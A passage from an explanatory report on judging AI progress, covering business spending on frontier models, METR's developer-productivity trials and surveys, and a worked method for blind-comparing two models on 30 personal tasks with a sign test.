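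This split between kinds of task fits what Karpathy described, except that here both groups had access to the same model. The complaints are also about a real problem, because if a new model solves harder problems but more often does something other than what was asked, it is worse for someone whose problems were never hard. Users' complaints are therefore good evidence about how useful a release is for ordinary work, but weak evidence about whether the model's ability has stopped growing.

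Businesses also seemed to lose some interest in the strongest models during 2026. The Information ran an article headlined *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* cites a study by Ramp, a company that handles business spending, which found that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August to 45% at the start of September. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that companies with rising bills realised they didn't always need the most advanced models. Some Claude users also objected to the safeguards on Fable 5.

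The eight-point fall in frontier models' share of spending in one month doesn't necessarily mean that anyone gave up a frontier model. If spending on frontier models had stayed the same, a 38% rise in spending on cheaper ones would have produced the same fall. The month also came just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, at the end of a long wait for a new record on Epoch's index, so buyers had no stronger model to move to. Big Technology notes that the share has gone up and down before.

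The level of spending may be more informative than the monthly change. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Meta's Muse Spark cost $1.25 and $4.25. If frontier models cost ten times as much per token as the others on average, their 45% share of spending buys only about 8% of the tokens. Most business use would then already go to models below the frontier, presumably because they are good enough for the work.

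Data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects programmers' applications to many models, seem to show the opposite. More than half of the requests for language models went to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four of the teams that had used it had switched to another. Clubic warns that these customers aren't typical, since they chose a tool that makes switching easy.

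But the newest models aren't always the strongest. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* lists the most widely used models on Vercel's service as Claude Sonnet 5.5 (26% of teams), Haiku 5.5 (22%), Haiku 4.5 (20%) and Opus 5.5 (18%). Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line, and none of the four belongs to the Fable class. Both sets of data are consistent with developers adopting new models quickly but paying for the strongest only when a task needs it. That would limit how much money AI companies can earn from each advance, but it wouldn't show that the advances had stopped.

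### When users overestimate the gains

Enthusiastic users can be as wrong as sceptical ones. METR's 2025 trial of 16 open-source developers (section 8) randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet on average they believed it had cut their time by roughly 20%.

Users can overestimate in good faith how much time AI saves them. Watching an agent write code takes less effort than writing it, so an hour of prompting and checking may feel shorter than an hour of programming. They also don't see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

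METR repeated the experiment with later tools and 57 developers, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw estimates in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 developers from that trial, retested | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

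The estimates for the later tools are more favourable, but both intervals include zero effect. The estimates probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to work without AI (section 8) and 30% to 50% withheld some tasks. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR therefore thinks developers were faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the data suggest "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't justify that claim, which depends on the interviews and on what the missing tasks would have shown.

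Developers may have had some idea where AI would help, even if they were bad at judging by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and estimated a 6% speedup across all tasks, and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted would be much shorter with AI.

The claims have grown since then. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI makes unimportant jobs quick to do. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly have advanced.

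The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. All three figures come from one questionnaire, with the first recalled and the last predicted, so the rise reflects what respondents now believe about progress. METR's trial covered the same spring of 2025 and found that AI slowed developers down. The trial involved different people and measured time rather than value, so both results can be true, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the recalled figure.

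METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public work from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth, though they may have adjusted too far. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually interested in AI.

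How much people exaggerate their gains probably changes as tools become more impressive to watch, so even repeated surveys can't replace a test with recorded results. Surveys would still show the right growth rate from year to year if the exaggeration stayed constant, for example if everyone always claimed twice the true gain.

### A fair test with one's own tasks

Anyone with access to both models can compare them on 30 of their own tasks. This is a better test than a public index of whether the stronger model is worth using for that person's work. The main difficulty is keeping the choice of tasks and the person's expectations from determining the result.

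1. Choose tasks near the limit of the weaker model, of a kind that it gets right about half the time. Write down the list before either model has tried any of them.
2. For each task, write down what counts as solved. A proof must have no gaps, for example, or a program must pass certain tests.
3. Give both models the same prompt and files in a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats turned off. Allow one attempt each.
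4. Record the date, the model's name and the reasoning setting. Check that ChatGPT hasn't switched to another model because of a usage limit.
5. Ask someone else to copy the answers into plain text, remove the models' names and shuffle the order. Mark them all before finding out which model wrote which.

A comparison between a free model and a paid one can mislead if the tasks aren't chosen in advance. Suppose someone collects 30 problems that the free model has just failed and gives them to the paid one. If both models have a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, the paid model will solve about 15. It will seem to have won by about 15 to nothing, even though the free model would also have solved about 15 on a second attempt.

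The tasks must also be hard enough for the models to differ, because a significant result needs at least six tasks that only one model solves (section 2).

Suppose the marking gives these results:

| | Free model solves | Free model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid model solves** | 8 | 10 |
| **Paid model fails** | 2 | 10 |

The paid model solved 18 tasks and the free one 10. As in section 2, only the 12 tasks on which they differed count, and the free model won two of these. If the models were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss. The free model wins two or fewer in 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences, a probability of 1.9%. A split this uneven could have favoured either model, so the two-sided probability for this sign test is twice that, about 0.04, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

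The evidence is therefore fairly good that the paid model is better at this person's hard tasks, but how much better is uncertain. The data are compatible with the paid model winning anywhere from 52% to 98% of the tasks on which the two differ. A split of eight to two would have given a probability of 0.11, which is inconclusive.

The models may differ even if the result is inconclusive. If the paid model's true advantage were as large as in this example, 30 tasks would give a significant result only a little more than half the time. A reader who gets eight to two should decide how many more tasks of the same kind to add, then run them all even if the probability drops below 0.05 partway through.

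As in section 3, the choice of settings depends on the question. Testing each model with the tools and thinking time its plan includes shows what the subscription buys, while giving every model the same tools and thinking time comes closer to comparing the models themselves.

Comparing a free model with a paid one shows the gap between them on one date. To measure progress, the same person can keep the 30 tasks private and give them to the best model again after the next release. Saving every answer lets that person mix the old answers with the new ones and mark both sets blind on the same day, even if the older model is no longer available.
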